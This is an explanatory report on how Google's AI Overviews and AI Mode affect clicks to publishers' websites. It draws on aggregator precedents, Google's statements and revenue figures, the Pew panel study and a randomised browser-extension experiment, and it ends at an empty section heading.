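# Google's AI search summaries, AI assistants and the open web

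## How search sent readers to websites before AI summaries

A search engine takes a question or a few keywords and returns links to web pages that may answer it. Google's has roughly 90% of the world market, according to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). For most of its history, people searched, picked a link and read the page on the site that had published it.

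In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the links for ordinary users in the United States. It has since added a conversational search page and has begun to add agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as monitoring listings or buying. People also ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT questions they used to type into a search engine. All of these products draw on the open web, the pages that anyone can publish, link to and read without a platform's permission. Many sites on the open web depend on visitors from search, and their earlier arrangement with Google is the baseline for judging what AI answers have changed.

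### From web page to search result

No central register of web pages exists, so Google has to find them. Its guide for site owners describes search in stages, starting with crawling. A program named Googlebot fetches pages, follows their links to other pages, and reads lists of addresses (sitemaps) that site owners submit. Googlebot slows down when a site returns server errors, and it does not fetch pages that the owner has closed to crawlers, usually through a text file named robots.txt.

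Google then indexes the pages it has fetched. It analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups near-identical pages together, and picks one from each group, the "canonical" page, as the version to show. It stores this information in the index, a database spread over thousands of computers. When someone types a query, Google searches this index rather than the live web and ranks the matching pages by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops, for example, gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong.

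Organic results are the links that Google ranks by its own judgement of relevance. Google does not accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher. It earns its money from paid results, which are labelled advertisements on the same page, and advertisers usually pay for each click. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite $102.9 billion of search advertising revenue in the United States in 2024, nearly 40% of all internet advertising revenue there. Google therefore has an interest in people starting their searches on its page, and some interest in what they do before leaving it.

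### What a visit is worth, and what Google owes for the page

A publisher, meaning here anyone who runs a website with their own content, can earn money from a visit in several ways. It can show advertisements and collect a small amount for each page viewed. A newspaper may hope that a reader who arrives from Google for one article will come back and eventually subscribe. Sites that review products often use affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader follows the link and buys something. The technology site Android Authority prints a notice above Rao's article *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (2026) that its affiliate links may earn it a commission. All of this income depends on the reader opening the page, because someone who reads a sentence from the article on Google's results page doesn't see the site's advertisements, subscription offers or affiliate links.

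Publishers let Google copy their pages because Google sent them readers, an arrangement they often call a bargain. Penske Media Corporation (2025), the owner of *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, explained in its complaint against Google how web traffic pays for its content. According to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain*, the company's lawyers later said that under the old arrangement publishers allowed the crawling, Google referred users to their sites, and the publishers earned revenue when those users clicked through.

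No contract governs this exchange between Google and publishers. Google does not promise in its guide to crawl, index or show a page, even one that follows all its rules. Publishers make no promise either, since they can block the crawler. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Penske's suit on 30 September 2026, holding that the publishers had pleaded only an "expectation" of traffic and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, 2026). The exchange was a habit that suited both sides, and it lasted as long as Google's results page consisted mainly of links.

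The number of readers that search delivers follows from a simple identity:

visits = searches × clicks per search

Suppose people make 1,000 searches on a subject in a day and click through to outside websites 600 times, or 0.6 clicks per search. If a change to the results page cuts clicks per search to 0.45, the same number of searches produces 450 visits. Searches would have to rise by a third, to about 1,333, to bring visits back to 600. In general, when clicks per search fall by a fraction d, searches must grow by d/(1 − d) to keep visits the same, so if clicks per search halve, searches must double.

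Google and publishers disagree largely about which factor in this identity changes, and by how much. Publishers point to falling clicks per search, while Google argues that a better search page leads people to search more. The total also doesn't show how visits are divided among sites, so one site can lose half its visits even if the total doesn't fall. A single site's visits from search equal the number of times its link appears multiplied by the click-through rate, the share of those appearances that end in a click.

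### Answers move onto the results page

Google's results page stopped being a plain list of links well before generative AI. In 2007 Google began mixing material from its own services, such as YouTube and Google Maps, into the results. In 2009 it started showing details from websites, such as a restaurant's ratings, under their links.

In 2012 Google introduced the Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places, organisations and things, and the relations between them. A search for a politician could now bring up a panel with a date of birth, an office and a spouse, so a searcher who wanted only the date of birth had no reason to visit a website. By 2014 search engines were also making wide use of featured snippets, which are passages copied word for word from one high-ranking page and placed above the other results with a link to the source. Unlike the panel, a snippet uses a particular publisher's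 sentences. It gives that publisher the best position on the page, but it may also give the reader enough to skip the visit.

A zero-click search is one after which the user opens no external website. People had always made some of these, because they mistyped a query or saw what they needed in a link's title, and the panels and snippets gave them more reasons not to click. Publishers cannot count these searches in their own statistics, because a reader who never opens the page sends no request to the publisher's server. Zero-click searches and clicks per search are related, but one can change without the other, since one person may open four links from a single search while three others open none.

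### What happened when news links disappeared

In the 2000s, publishers and news aggregators were already disputing whether text on a platform's page kept readers from visiting the original site. An aggregator such as Google News, launched in 2002, collects headlines from many outlets, often with a few sentences and a photograph, and links to the full articles. Publishers complained that people read the headlines and went no further. Google replied that the service sent them readers, and in December 2009 it said it was sending a billion clicks a month to 25,000 publishers.

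The publishers argued that the aggregator was a substitute for their sites, meaning that people used it instead of them, and Google argued that it was a complement, meaning that it led people to use them more. Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, define the two economic terms precisely. Suppose a reader has a fixed amount of time for news. Without an aggregator, the reader reads an amount A on publishers' sites. With one, the reader reads an amount B on those sites by the old routes (home pages, search, social media), an amount C by clicking on the aggregator's links, and an amount H on the aggregator's own front page. They assume that B + C + H is larger than A, because the aggregator makes news easier to find. The aggregator is a complement if B + C is at least as large as A, and a substitute if B + C is smaller. So readers can be better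 informed while publishers lose traffic, if enough of the reading happens on the aggregator's front page.

A Spanish copyright reform required aggregators to pay a fee to any publisher whose stories they linked to with an excerpt, and publishers could not waive it. Google News carried no advertising, and Google closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014 rather than pay. In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil (2016) compared daily visits to Spanish newspapers before and after the closure with visits to French newspapers, whose readers still had Google News. In the later journal version, they found that the closure cut daily visits to Spanish outlets by 8% to 14%, with larger losses at outlets that had fewer visits to begin with. They also found some evidence that advertising revenue fell. In the 2016 draft, direct visits, from people who typed in a newspaper's address or used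 a bookmark, fell by 14%. If Google News had been drawing readers away from the papers' home pages, direct visits should have risen after it closed. Calzada and Gil suggest that the aggregator had been making people aware of newspapers that they then visited directly.

Athey and colleagues studied the same closure through the browsing records of more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products and had agreed to share their data. They matched each of 2,317 Google News users with a non-user who read the same amount and kind of news once the service had closed and neither could use it, and then compared what the pairs had read before the closure. The Google News users had read about 20% more news in total and viewed about 10% more pages on publishers' own sites, so Google News was a complement by the definition above.

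Google News increased page views by about 26% at outlets outside the 20 largest. The 20 largest had no detectable gain, because their article pages gained roughly as many readers as their home pages lost. This difference matters for any later comparison with AI answers. Since home pages bring in a large share of advertising revenue, a big newspaper could plausibly lose money even if its total traffic stayed the same, and the lobbying for the Spanish fee had come mainly from big newspapers. The study covers only desktop users of Microsoft software, and Microsoft Research supported the work, but its estimate for publishers' page views falls within the range that Calzada and Gil found using different data and a different control group.

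In a smaller case in Germany, Google kept the links but shortened the text. From October 2014, publishers who wanted a normal listing in Google News had to give up any claim to payment. More than 200 refused, and Google then showed only short excerpts of their stories. The journal version of Calzada and Gil's study reports no significant effect across all the outlets that refused, but visits to those of Axel Springer, one of the country's largest publishers, fell by 8%. The publishers soon gave in. For Axel Springer, at least, longer excerpts on Google's page seem to have brought readers in. But some of the lost visits may have gone to rivals whose stories still appeared with full excerpts, in which case the drop would be a poor guide to what happens when every publisher's text changes length at once.

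The closest precedent for a complete text on Google's own page is Google News's hosting of articles by the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, in the United States. Google hosted the articles under a licence, but removed them for about seven weeks from 23 December 2009 while the two sides were renegotiating. Yahoo! News kept them throughout, so *Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) could use Yahoo! News users as a comparison. The study aimed to separate a "scanning effect", in which people read the aggregator's text and stop, from a "traffic effect", in which the text prompts them to read further elsewhere.

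Visits to Google News hardly changed when the AP stories vanished, which is evidence against scanning. But 28% fewer of its users went on to a news site afterwards, relative to users of Yahoo! News. Chiou and Tucker estimate that American news sites lost about 110 million visits a month. The drop was mainly at sites with local content and at national titles known for quality. The period included Christmas, and the comparison accounts for that only if users of both services change their habits in the same way over the holidays. Still, it is striking that publishers gained from Google News displaying whole articles.

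### Why a written answer may behave differently

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan review the same evidence and agree that it mostly supports the complement view, but they warn against applying it directly to AI summaries. Aggregators mainly send people to pages, whereas a written answer can satisfy them without a click.

In Athey and colleagues' terms, the answer adds to H, reading on the platform's own page, and may reduce C, the clicks that leave it. A headline tells the reader that a story exists but withholds most of it, while an answer is meant to leave little out. Even the AP articles were usually shortened versions of longer stories in member newspapers, so someone who had read a short AP item about the economic slump in Michigan could go on to the *Detroit News* for more. A person who asks how long to boil an egg has no similar reason to read further once the question is answered.

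People also use search engines and news aggregators differently. They open an aggregator to browse, and many will read as long as something interests them. They often come to a search engine with one question and stop once they have the answer. This is a reason to expect any damage to fall hardest on sites that supply facts and short explanations, and to be milder where the reader wants the page itself, such as a long review, a forum argument or a piece of reporting. The aggregator studies cannot test this expectation because they covered almost only news.

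The layout of the results page also discourages clicks, because the AI summary sits above the organic results and pushes them down. The summary merges several sources into one text, so the reader has less reason to choose any of them. Google argues that the summary makes searching easier, that it links to helpful pages, and that people search more when searching is easier. This argument has some force, since publishers' similar fears about Google News turned out to be mostly wrong. Evidence from Spain suggests that small outlets gained most from Google News because it introduced them to people who would never have typed in their addresses. An AI summary that cites an obscure site could help it in the same way, though the summary links to only a limited set of sources.

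Another difference is that Google News in Spain carried no advertising, whereas Google has been placing advertisements in its AI summaries, so it can earn money from readers who never leave. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan raise the possibility of a feedback loop in which publishers who get fewer visits have less reason to write the pages the summaries draw on. Whether the loop starts depends on the number of clicks per search and the total number of searches. Researchers can measure clicks per search by watching a panel of users, but the total number of searches is recorded in Google's own logs.

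## Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode

AI Overviews appear on Google's ordinary results page without the user asking for them. AI Mode is a conversational page with its own tab, where the user gets generated text with links instead of a ranked list and can ask follow-up questions. Both use the index and ranking systems behind Google's ordinary results. In its current guide for site owners, Google explains much of the process with the example of someone who searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

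### One search, step by step

Google's systems first decide whether to show an overview for the lawn question. According to an earlier Google guide, *AI features and your website*, overviews appear only when they are "additive to classic Search", and often don't appear. Google has also said that it needs high confidence in the answer and withholds overviews on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or rapidly changing topics. It does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders have to infer them from the results.

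For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, and were markedly less common on political topics. Google's systems may not be responding to the phrasing itself, since a question also suggests that the searcher wants an explanation. Either way, a "how to" search about weeds is a strong candidate for an Overview. AI Mode can skip the decision about whether to show a written answer, because anyone who opens it has already asked for one.

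The next step is grounding, in which Google's ranking systems retrieve current pages from the index and the model writes its answer from them. Without grounding, the answer could include nothing newer than the model's training data and would have no particular page to link to. A page qualifies if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet of it, unless the owner has used a recent setting to withdraw the site from AI features. Google says that special files or markup for AI systems make no difference.

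In query fan-out, the model writes several queries related to the user's and sends them out at the same time. For the lawn, Google's examples are one query about which herbicides work best, one about getting rid of weeds without chemicals and one about preventing them. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search division, said on a Google podcast that the system retrieves results for each sub-query and combines them into one answer, as the trade site Search Engine Journal reported. Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, has spoken of tens, hundreds or even thousands of sub-queries for one request in AI Mode, according to *Explaining AI Mode* (2026) by Luis Rijo, the founder of PPC Land, a trade site about online advertising.

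With fan-out, a gardening blog that ranks nowhere for the original question can still supply part of the answer if it ranks well for weeding without chemicals. A searcher who would once have typed those three queries and looked through three pages of links now reads one answer.

A customised Gemini model then writes the overview, working alongside Google's ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph. Google says that overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different text and links in each. The models also change often. AI Mode began on a version of Gemini 2.0 in March 2025, moved to Gemini 2.5 that May, took Gemini 3 Flash as its default in December, and switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Rijo notes that by August, people who tested it disagreed about which model most users were getting. Outside measurements of these products therefore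 describe them only as they were when the measurements were taken.

Google says that its models look for further supporting pages while producing the response, and that this gives a wider set of links than a classic search. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same query. They take this as a sign that Google selects sources for overviews differently from how it ranks results. That may be right, but fan-out would produce the same pattern even if the ranking were identical, because the best page for a related search on preventing weeds need not rank for the original question about fixing a lawn that already has them.

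Experiments in May 2025 by DEJAN, a search marketing agency, suggested that AI Mode retrieves pages through FastSearch, a quicker and less accurate system that came to light in the American antitrust case against Google. A system that needs less computing would make sense if one request can set off hundreds of searches. Google has not confirmed this, and its guide refers only to its "core Search ranking systems".

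Finally, Google places the overview above the organic results, with a "Show more" button if it is long. Advertisements can appear above or below it in more than 200 markets, and Google sells these through its usual auction. Advertisements inside the overview are a separate product. As of August 2026 they ran only in English and in twelve countries, including the United States, India and Australia, according to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Google matches them to both the query and the text of the overview, so an advertisement for weedkiller is more likely to appear if the overview discusses herbicides. It excludes some subjects, including health, finance and politics.

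Advertisers can neither opt in to nor opt out of appearing inside overviews, and they get no separate figures for ads shown there, so outsiders have to count these ads themselves. In November 2025 Adthena, a company that monitors search advertising, found ads inside overviews on about 13 of 25,000 results pages (0.052%).

### From an experiment to the search box

Google introduced the feature in May 2023 as the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that users had to switch on. It renamed the feature AI Overviews for the US launch in May 2024. Within days, absurd answers went viral, including a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google continued the rollout, which reached seven countries in 2024 and 229 countries and territories by 2025.

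AI Mode followed on 5 March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States. Google opened it to everyone there in May and extended it to 40 languages by October. For a while the company seemed unsure how prominent to make it. In September 2025 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, posted that AI Mode would become the default search experience, and two days later said he had not meant it would replace the main search page. In December Google began testing a way for mobile users to go straight from an overview to AI Mode.

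The test became the standard design on 19 May 2026. In *A new era for AI Search*, Google called its new search box the biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years. The box expands to fit long questions, suggests ways to phrase them, and accepts text, images, files, videos and open browser tabs. Google also announced search agents that day, but the more important change for ordinary searches was that users everywhere could now type a follow-up question under an overview and continue in AI Mode, which remembers what they have already asked.

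After reading the overview, the person with the weedy lawn might wonder whether a herbicide is safe for dogs. Before the redesign, they would usually have typed a new search and received a new page of links, perhaps with an overview. Now they can ask the question directly in a conversation in which Google generates every reply. The rule that keeps overviews off many results pages does not apply to the conversation. Google says that the links become more relevant as the conversation goes on. Users have no setting that turns the AI features off, and the main workaround is a "Web" filter that shows plain links.

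Google reported more than 2 billion monthly users for AI Overviews in July 2025. By late October 2026, AI Overviews had about 2.5 billion and AI Mode about 1 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026). AI Mode had already passed 1 billion by the time of the May redesign, when Google also said that the number of questions people asked it had more than doubled every quarter since launch.

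Google shows AI Overviews to people who came for ordinary search results, so the 2.5 billion figure counts people who have seen at least one in a month. AI Mode's billion monthly users is closer to a count of people who chose it, at least until the redesign made it the natural next step after an overview. Google's earlier figure for AI Mode, 75 million in October 2025, counted daily users, so comparing it with the billion monthly users overstates the growth.

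### How often an overview appears

Published estimates of how often Google shows an overview range from about one search in seven to about two in five. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, studied searches its panel members made in March 2025. A randomised experiment in January 2026 recorded its participants' searches.

| Searches counted | Share with an overview |
|---|---|
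| All trending queries, spring 2026 (Xu and colleagues) | 13.7% |
| Trending queries phrased as questions | 64.7% |
| Other trending queries | 9.5% |
| Searches by Pew's panel | about 18% |
| Searches in the January 2026 experiment | about 42% |

The mix of queries accounts for some of the spread. If q is the share of queries that are questions, and the two rates that Xu and colleagues measured hold generally, then

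overall share = 64.7% × q + 9.5% × (1 − q)

An overall share of 13.7% implies that only about 7.6% of the trending queries were questions. Pew's 18% would require about 15% of queries to be questions, which is plausible for ordinary people's searches. The experiment's 42% would require 59%, which is hard to believe because much everyday searching consists of typing the name of a company, product or person.

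The gradual spread of overviews can't explain the difference between the experiment and the trending queries, because the experiment came first. One likely cause is subject matter. A query usually trends because something is happening, and Google says it holds overviews back on rapidly changing topics. The list of trends therefore overrepresents searches that get no overview and underrepresents the settled, practical questions that people ask every day. The method may matter too. Xu and colleagues used an automated browser with no history, running on a server in Virginia, while the experiment observed real people. Their 13.7% is a sound estimate for trending queries but probably too low for searches in general.

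The estimated effect on publishers depends heavily on which figure is used. Suppose an overview halves the clicks on searches where it appears, and those searches would otherwise have produced an average number of clicks. If overviews appear on 13.7% of searches, clicks per search fall by about 7%, and searches must grow by about 7% to keep total clicks the same. If they appear on 42%, clicks per search fall by 21%, and searches must grow by about 27%.

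### Google's case

Google's main argument is that searches are growing because people ask more when they can ask harder questions. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that queries were at an all-time high (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). Search use set another record during the football World Cup that summer. In October he said that queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, Associated Press). Questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*), which fits Google's account of people bringing it problems they would not have tried to put into keywords.

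In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, also credited both overviews and AI Mode with an "incremental increase" in queries, and said that AI features were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. He gave no figure for the additional searches, or for the clicks that the same searches would have produced without AI answers. If "billions" means three billion, that is a little more than one click a week for each monthly user of overviews. This is a lot of traffic, but without a figure for clicks in the absence of AI answers, it could be a gain for websites or a heavy loss.

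Google also says that overviews have led people to visit a greater diversity of websites, and fan-out could plausibly have this effect. Its earlier guide said that clicks from pages with overviews are "higher quality" because those visitors tend to stay longer on the site. That may well be true and still be bad news for publishers. If an overview satisfies the people who wanted a quick fact, only the more interested ones click through, so the average visit gets longer even though nobody stays longer than before. The current guide says only that such visitors "may be more inclined" to engage with a site.

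Pichai said in April that the cost of Google's core AI responses had fallen by more than 30% since the company moved both products to Gemini 3, and in July that AI Mode's responses cost less than at any time since its launch. An ordinary results page needs no generated text, so this cost affects how often Google can show AI answers.

### Advertising in AI answers

Advertisements pay for these answers, and Google has been slower to sell them in AI Mode than on the results page. It announced tests there in September 2025, introduced shopping advertisements in February 2026 and added several formats in May, including one that lets a potential customer talk with an advertiser's AI system. Conversational searches are harder to sell advertisements against because advertisers traditionally bid on keywords, and few will have bid on the exact words of a long question. Google addresses this with AI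 Max, a tool that chooses which searches an advertisement appears on without relying on the advertiser's keyword list. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said in July that it opened up searches that had been hard to make money from, Search Engine Journal reported. Results for advertisers are less clear. The agency Smarter Ecommerce studied more than 250 retail campaigns in 2025 and found that AI Max returned 35% less revenue for each dollar spent than older ways of matching advertisements to searches.

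For about a year, the new search pages and the advertising business grew together. Search revenue rose 14.5% year on year in the third quarter of 2025, 17% in the fourth and 19% in the first quarter of 2026. Growth slipped to 17% in the second quarter. On 28 October 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported growth of only 12% for the third quarter, to $63.3 billion. An analyst asked why revenue growth was slowing while query growth was speeding up. Schindler gave several reasons, including that people were using AI Mode more and that it earns less than traditional search.

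Alphabet's accounts show that paid clicks rose by 8% in the third quarter and the average price of a click by 4%, which together make up the 12% growth (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Paid clicks rose by 11% over the first nine months of the year, so they grew more slowly in the third quarter than in the first two. If searches grew by more than 8%, which is likely given Pichai's description, then people clicked on fewer advertisements per search. Publishers similarly complain that people click on fewer organic results.

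Some commentary overstates what the figures show. Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, wrote that fewer users are seeing and clicking on the advertisements. Total paid clicks are still rising, however. He correctly noted that search had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, but this was mainly because the company's cloud computing business doubled in a year. If cloud revenue had stayed the same, search would still bring in about 57% of the total. Landymore's example of a marketer who cut one client's monthly search budget from $2,000 to $500 shows that some advertisers are leaving, but not how many.

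Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% the day after the results, their worst day since the company went public in 2004. Newsroom America attributed the fall largely to worry about spending on AI infrastructure, which may reach $205 billion this year, so the share price is a poor measure of what AI Mode costs Google.

The slowdown complicates the common criticism that overviews take revenue from publishers and preserve Google's. Xu and colleagues reached this conclusion after finding that at least 50.6% of the pages cited in overviews carry display advertising, while Google's advertisements keep running on the results pages, sometimes above the overview. The criticism is fair for the results page, where Google can sell space around the answer. It fits AI Mode less well, because each search that moves there currently earns Google less too. The company appears to be accepting lower earnings now to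 keep people from taking their questions to ChatGPT, and it expects to raise them later.

Two days after Schindler's remark, one user posted a screenshot of a Google search bar without its AI Mode button, and some news sites reported that Google was testing removing the button. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Is AI Mode doomed?* that Barry Schwartz, who covers search for the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, could not reproduce the change. In the same week, Google extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries.

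## A randomised experiment on clicks

Google chooses which searches get an overview, and it favours questions. Someone with a question may click less than someone looking for a particular shop, even on a page of plain links. A difference in clicks between searches with and without overviews could therefore come from the kind of search. A sound test needs to compare the same kinds of search with and without the overview.

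### Pew's comparison

The best-known figures come from a study that was not randomised. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. The panel made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. In April the researchers ran each search again, saved the results page and noted whether it had an AI overview. If the next address a person had opened after the original search matched a link on the saved page, the researchers counted it as a click on that link.

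People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of their visits to pages with an overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, against 16% of visits to pages without one.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same records with a statistical model that allowed for each search's length and wording and each person's general tendency to click. The gap remained. For a plain keyword search, the odds of a click were about half as high with an overview, and the gap narrowed as searches got longer. The researchers say they cannot make causal claims from such data, since a model can only allow for differences that someone has measured.

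In a statement quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, Google said the Pew study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent search traffic. It also said it sent billions of clicks to websites every day and had seen no significant drop in total web traffic. Steady total traffic does not contradict Pew, because growth in searches can offset a fall in clicks per search.

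Another of the article's objections was that Pew's searches were a tiny fraction of the roughly 500 billion that Google handles in a month. This objection is weak, because a sample's precision depends on its size and on how researchers picked its members, and hardly at all on the fraction of the total it covers. The delay between the original searches and the repeats is a real flaw. Overviews appear and disappear over time, so Pew must have put some searches in the wrong group. But such errors usually mix the two groups and make the difference between them look smaller than it is. Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately* quotes Aaron Smith of Pew, who told the BBC that the findings were broadly consistent with those of web analytics firms.

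### How the experiment worked

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University randomly determined which users saw AI overviews. They built a Chrome browser extension that could alter a Google results page as it loaded and that recorded what the user clicked.

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer that they used for more than filling in surveys. The extension checked their previous 20 days of browsing and turned away anyone with fewer than 10 visits to Google, 25 different websites or 10 active days. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey, 1,065 reached the main study, according to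 PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen removed 19 people who rated search results for Google, because they do not search like ordinary users.

The extension then assigned each person at random to one of three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people used Google as normal, with overviews whenever Google showed them.
- 374 people used Google without overviews. The extension deleted each one and moved the other results up to fill the space.
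- 295 people went to AI Mode every time they searched.

Google still sent the overviews to the second group, so the extension could record every search on which one would have appeared. Agarwal and Sen could therefore take only the searches that triggered an overview and compare those where people saw it with those where they didn't.

The deletion was hard to notice. In a survey at the end, over 95% of the first two groups said that they had seen no change to their search pages or weren't sure. Sen told a seminar that only one participant thought the study was about AI Overviews, according to *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) by Courtney Radsch, a critic of Google at the Open Markets Institute who led the discussion there. Participants who didn't know what the study was testing couldn't easily adjust their behaviour to suit it.

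Agarwal and Sen (2026) also publicly registered their plan for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* the day before recruitment began. The plan listed the outcomes and main subgroups, which made it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result. They had planned for about 1,500 participants but had fewer, so their estimates are somewhat less precise than they intended.

### What happened to clicks

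The April 2026 draft covers 70,132 searches by the first two groups. An external click is a click from anywhere on the results page to a website outside Google, excluding advertisements. Opening three such links from one search counts as three external clicks.

| April 2026 draft | Normal Google | Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| External clicks per search, where an overview was due | 0.38 | 0.61 | n/a |
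| Zero-click searches, where an overview was due | 72% | 54% | n/a |
| External clicks per search, where none was due | 0.63 | 0.66 | n/a |
| Zero-click searches, where none was due | 50% | 47% | n/a |
| External clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Zero-click searches, all searches | 60% | 50% | 70% |

On the affected searches, overviews cut external clicks by 38% and made a zero-click search a third more likely. The effects are slightly larger in a June 2026 revision. According to PPC Land, the revised figures are 0.37 clicks with an overview and 0.62 without, a fall of 39.8%, and zero-click shares of 73% with an overview and 54% without.

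Searches that triggered no overview serve as a check. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so the two groups should have behaved alike, and the small gap between them (0.63 clicks against 0.66) could be due to chance. Even if people in the group without overviews did tend to click slightly more, subtracting that gap would still leave a fall of about a third.

After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups. Clicks per search rose among people who lost overviews and fell among people who got them back, Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports. By then participants had received their bonus and could remove the extension, and about 60% kept it, so this second phase covers a self-selected group. But a permanent difference between the two groups could not have made the effect reverse when they swapped.

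Pew compared searches with and without overviews in its panel. The same comparison within the experiment's normal Google group gives 0.38 clicks against 0.63, a gap of 40%, close to the 38% from the random comparison. Pew's method works here because, even without overviews, the searches that Google picks for them would have drawn almost as many clicks as the others.

Pew's result is also close to the experiment's once the definitions match. Adding the 1% who clicked a cited source to the 8% who clicked a result gives 9%, against 15% without a summary, a fall of 40%. In the experiment, the share of searches with at least one external click fell from 46% to 28%, a fall of 39%. Pew's click rates are much lower both with and without summaries, probably in part because Pew could not count clicks on results that had dropped off the page by April. The proportional fall seems more reliable than either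 study's click rates.

### Which links lost visits

Overviews appeared above all the organic results on more than 80% of the searches that triggered one. On those searches, clicks fell by nearly half, from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Where the overview appeared lower down, clicks were almost the same with it (0.68) as without it (0.69).

Agarwal and Sen warn against concluding that moving overviews down the page would give publishers their visitors back, because Google chooses the position, presumably based on the search. The high click rate on searches with an overview low on the page suggests that people making them wanted a website anyway. Only an experiment that moved the same overview up and down could separate the effect of position from the effect of the search.

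The first organic result lost the most clicks. It received 0.23 clicks per search when the extension had removed an overview from the top of the page, and 0.12 when the overview was shown. The second and third results lost less, and those further down had few clicks to lose. A site ranked first therefore loses about half its clicks on such a search, even though its ranking hasn't changed.

In the revised paper, 71% of searches were informational, meaning that the person wanted to find something out. Google showed or would have shown an overview on 53% of these, compared with 15% of navigational searches, made to reach a particular website, and 6% of transactional ones, such as those made to buy something. Informational searches therefore account for about nine in ten overviews. Overviews reduced clicks on informational searches by 0.26 per search. Agarwal and Sen found no reliable effect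 on the other types, though they had far fewer cases to analyse. This supports the expectation that sites supplying facts and explanations lose more clicks than sites that people want to visit for their own sake.

Links inside the overview replaced few of the clicks that websites as a whole lost. They produced about 7% of the external clicks on searches with an overview, according to Radsch, or about 8% according to Agarwal and Sen's own summary. Seven per cent of 0.37 clicks per search is about one click for every 40 searches. The links below the overview lost roughly ten times as many.

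### From affected searches to all searches

A 38% fall on some searches is a smaller fall across all of them. Overall clicks per search are an average of the two kinds of search, weighted by how common each is:

normal Google: 0.43 × 0.38 + 0.57 × 0.63 ≈ 0.52

overviews hidden: 0.41 × 0.61 + 0.59 × 0.66 ≈ 0.64

The drop from 0.64 to 0.52 clicks per search is about 19%. Part of it comes from a small gap between the two groups on searches where the extension changed nothing. If both groups had averaged 0.65 clicks on each of those searches, and overviews had been due on 42% of searches in each group, the drop would be about 15%. Overviews probably removed between 15% and 19% of these users' clicks per search.

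If overviews appeared on 18% of searches, as Pew recorded in March 2025, the same effect on each affected search would lower the total by only about 7%. These figures are for an average website, and individual sites can do better or worse. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, for example, estimate the effect on Wikipedia alone.

Searches would have to grow by 18% to 23% to make up the loss. Agarwal and Sen found no such growth. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those with overviews made 98 searches on average and those without made 93, a difference well within chance. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22 fewer searches without overviews to about 12 more. Eighteen fewer would have been enough to offset the larger estimate of the loss.

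Counting each person's total clicks avoids the problem, because the total includes any change in how much people search. Over two weeks, people with overviews made about 51 external clicks and people without them made about 60, so overviews lowered total visits by about 15%, even after allowing for the five extra searches. The gap is statistically clear for searches that were due an overview (16 clicks against 23.5) and much less certain for the rest.

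The experiment shows how overviews affect the searches people already make, but it is a weak test of Google's claim that people learn to ask harder questions and so search more. That learning may take months. Participants had been seeing overviews for up to 20 months before the study, and most of those who lost them did not notice, so they had little reason to change their search habits within two weeks.

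On searches that would normally trigger an overview, users clicked on advertisements 0.02 times per search, with or without the overview. Clicks on other parts of Google, such as its image results, did not change noticeably either. In this sample, then, overviews reduced clicks on organic results but not on advertisements. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that advertisement clicks are so rare that the experiment could have missed a moderate change. Still, the steady rate of advertisement clicks fits Google's explanation that its slower revenue growth in late 2026 came partly from AI Mode rather than from overviews.

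### Whether the lost visits were worth having

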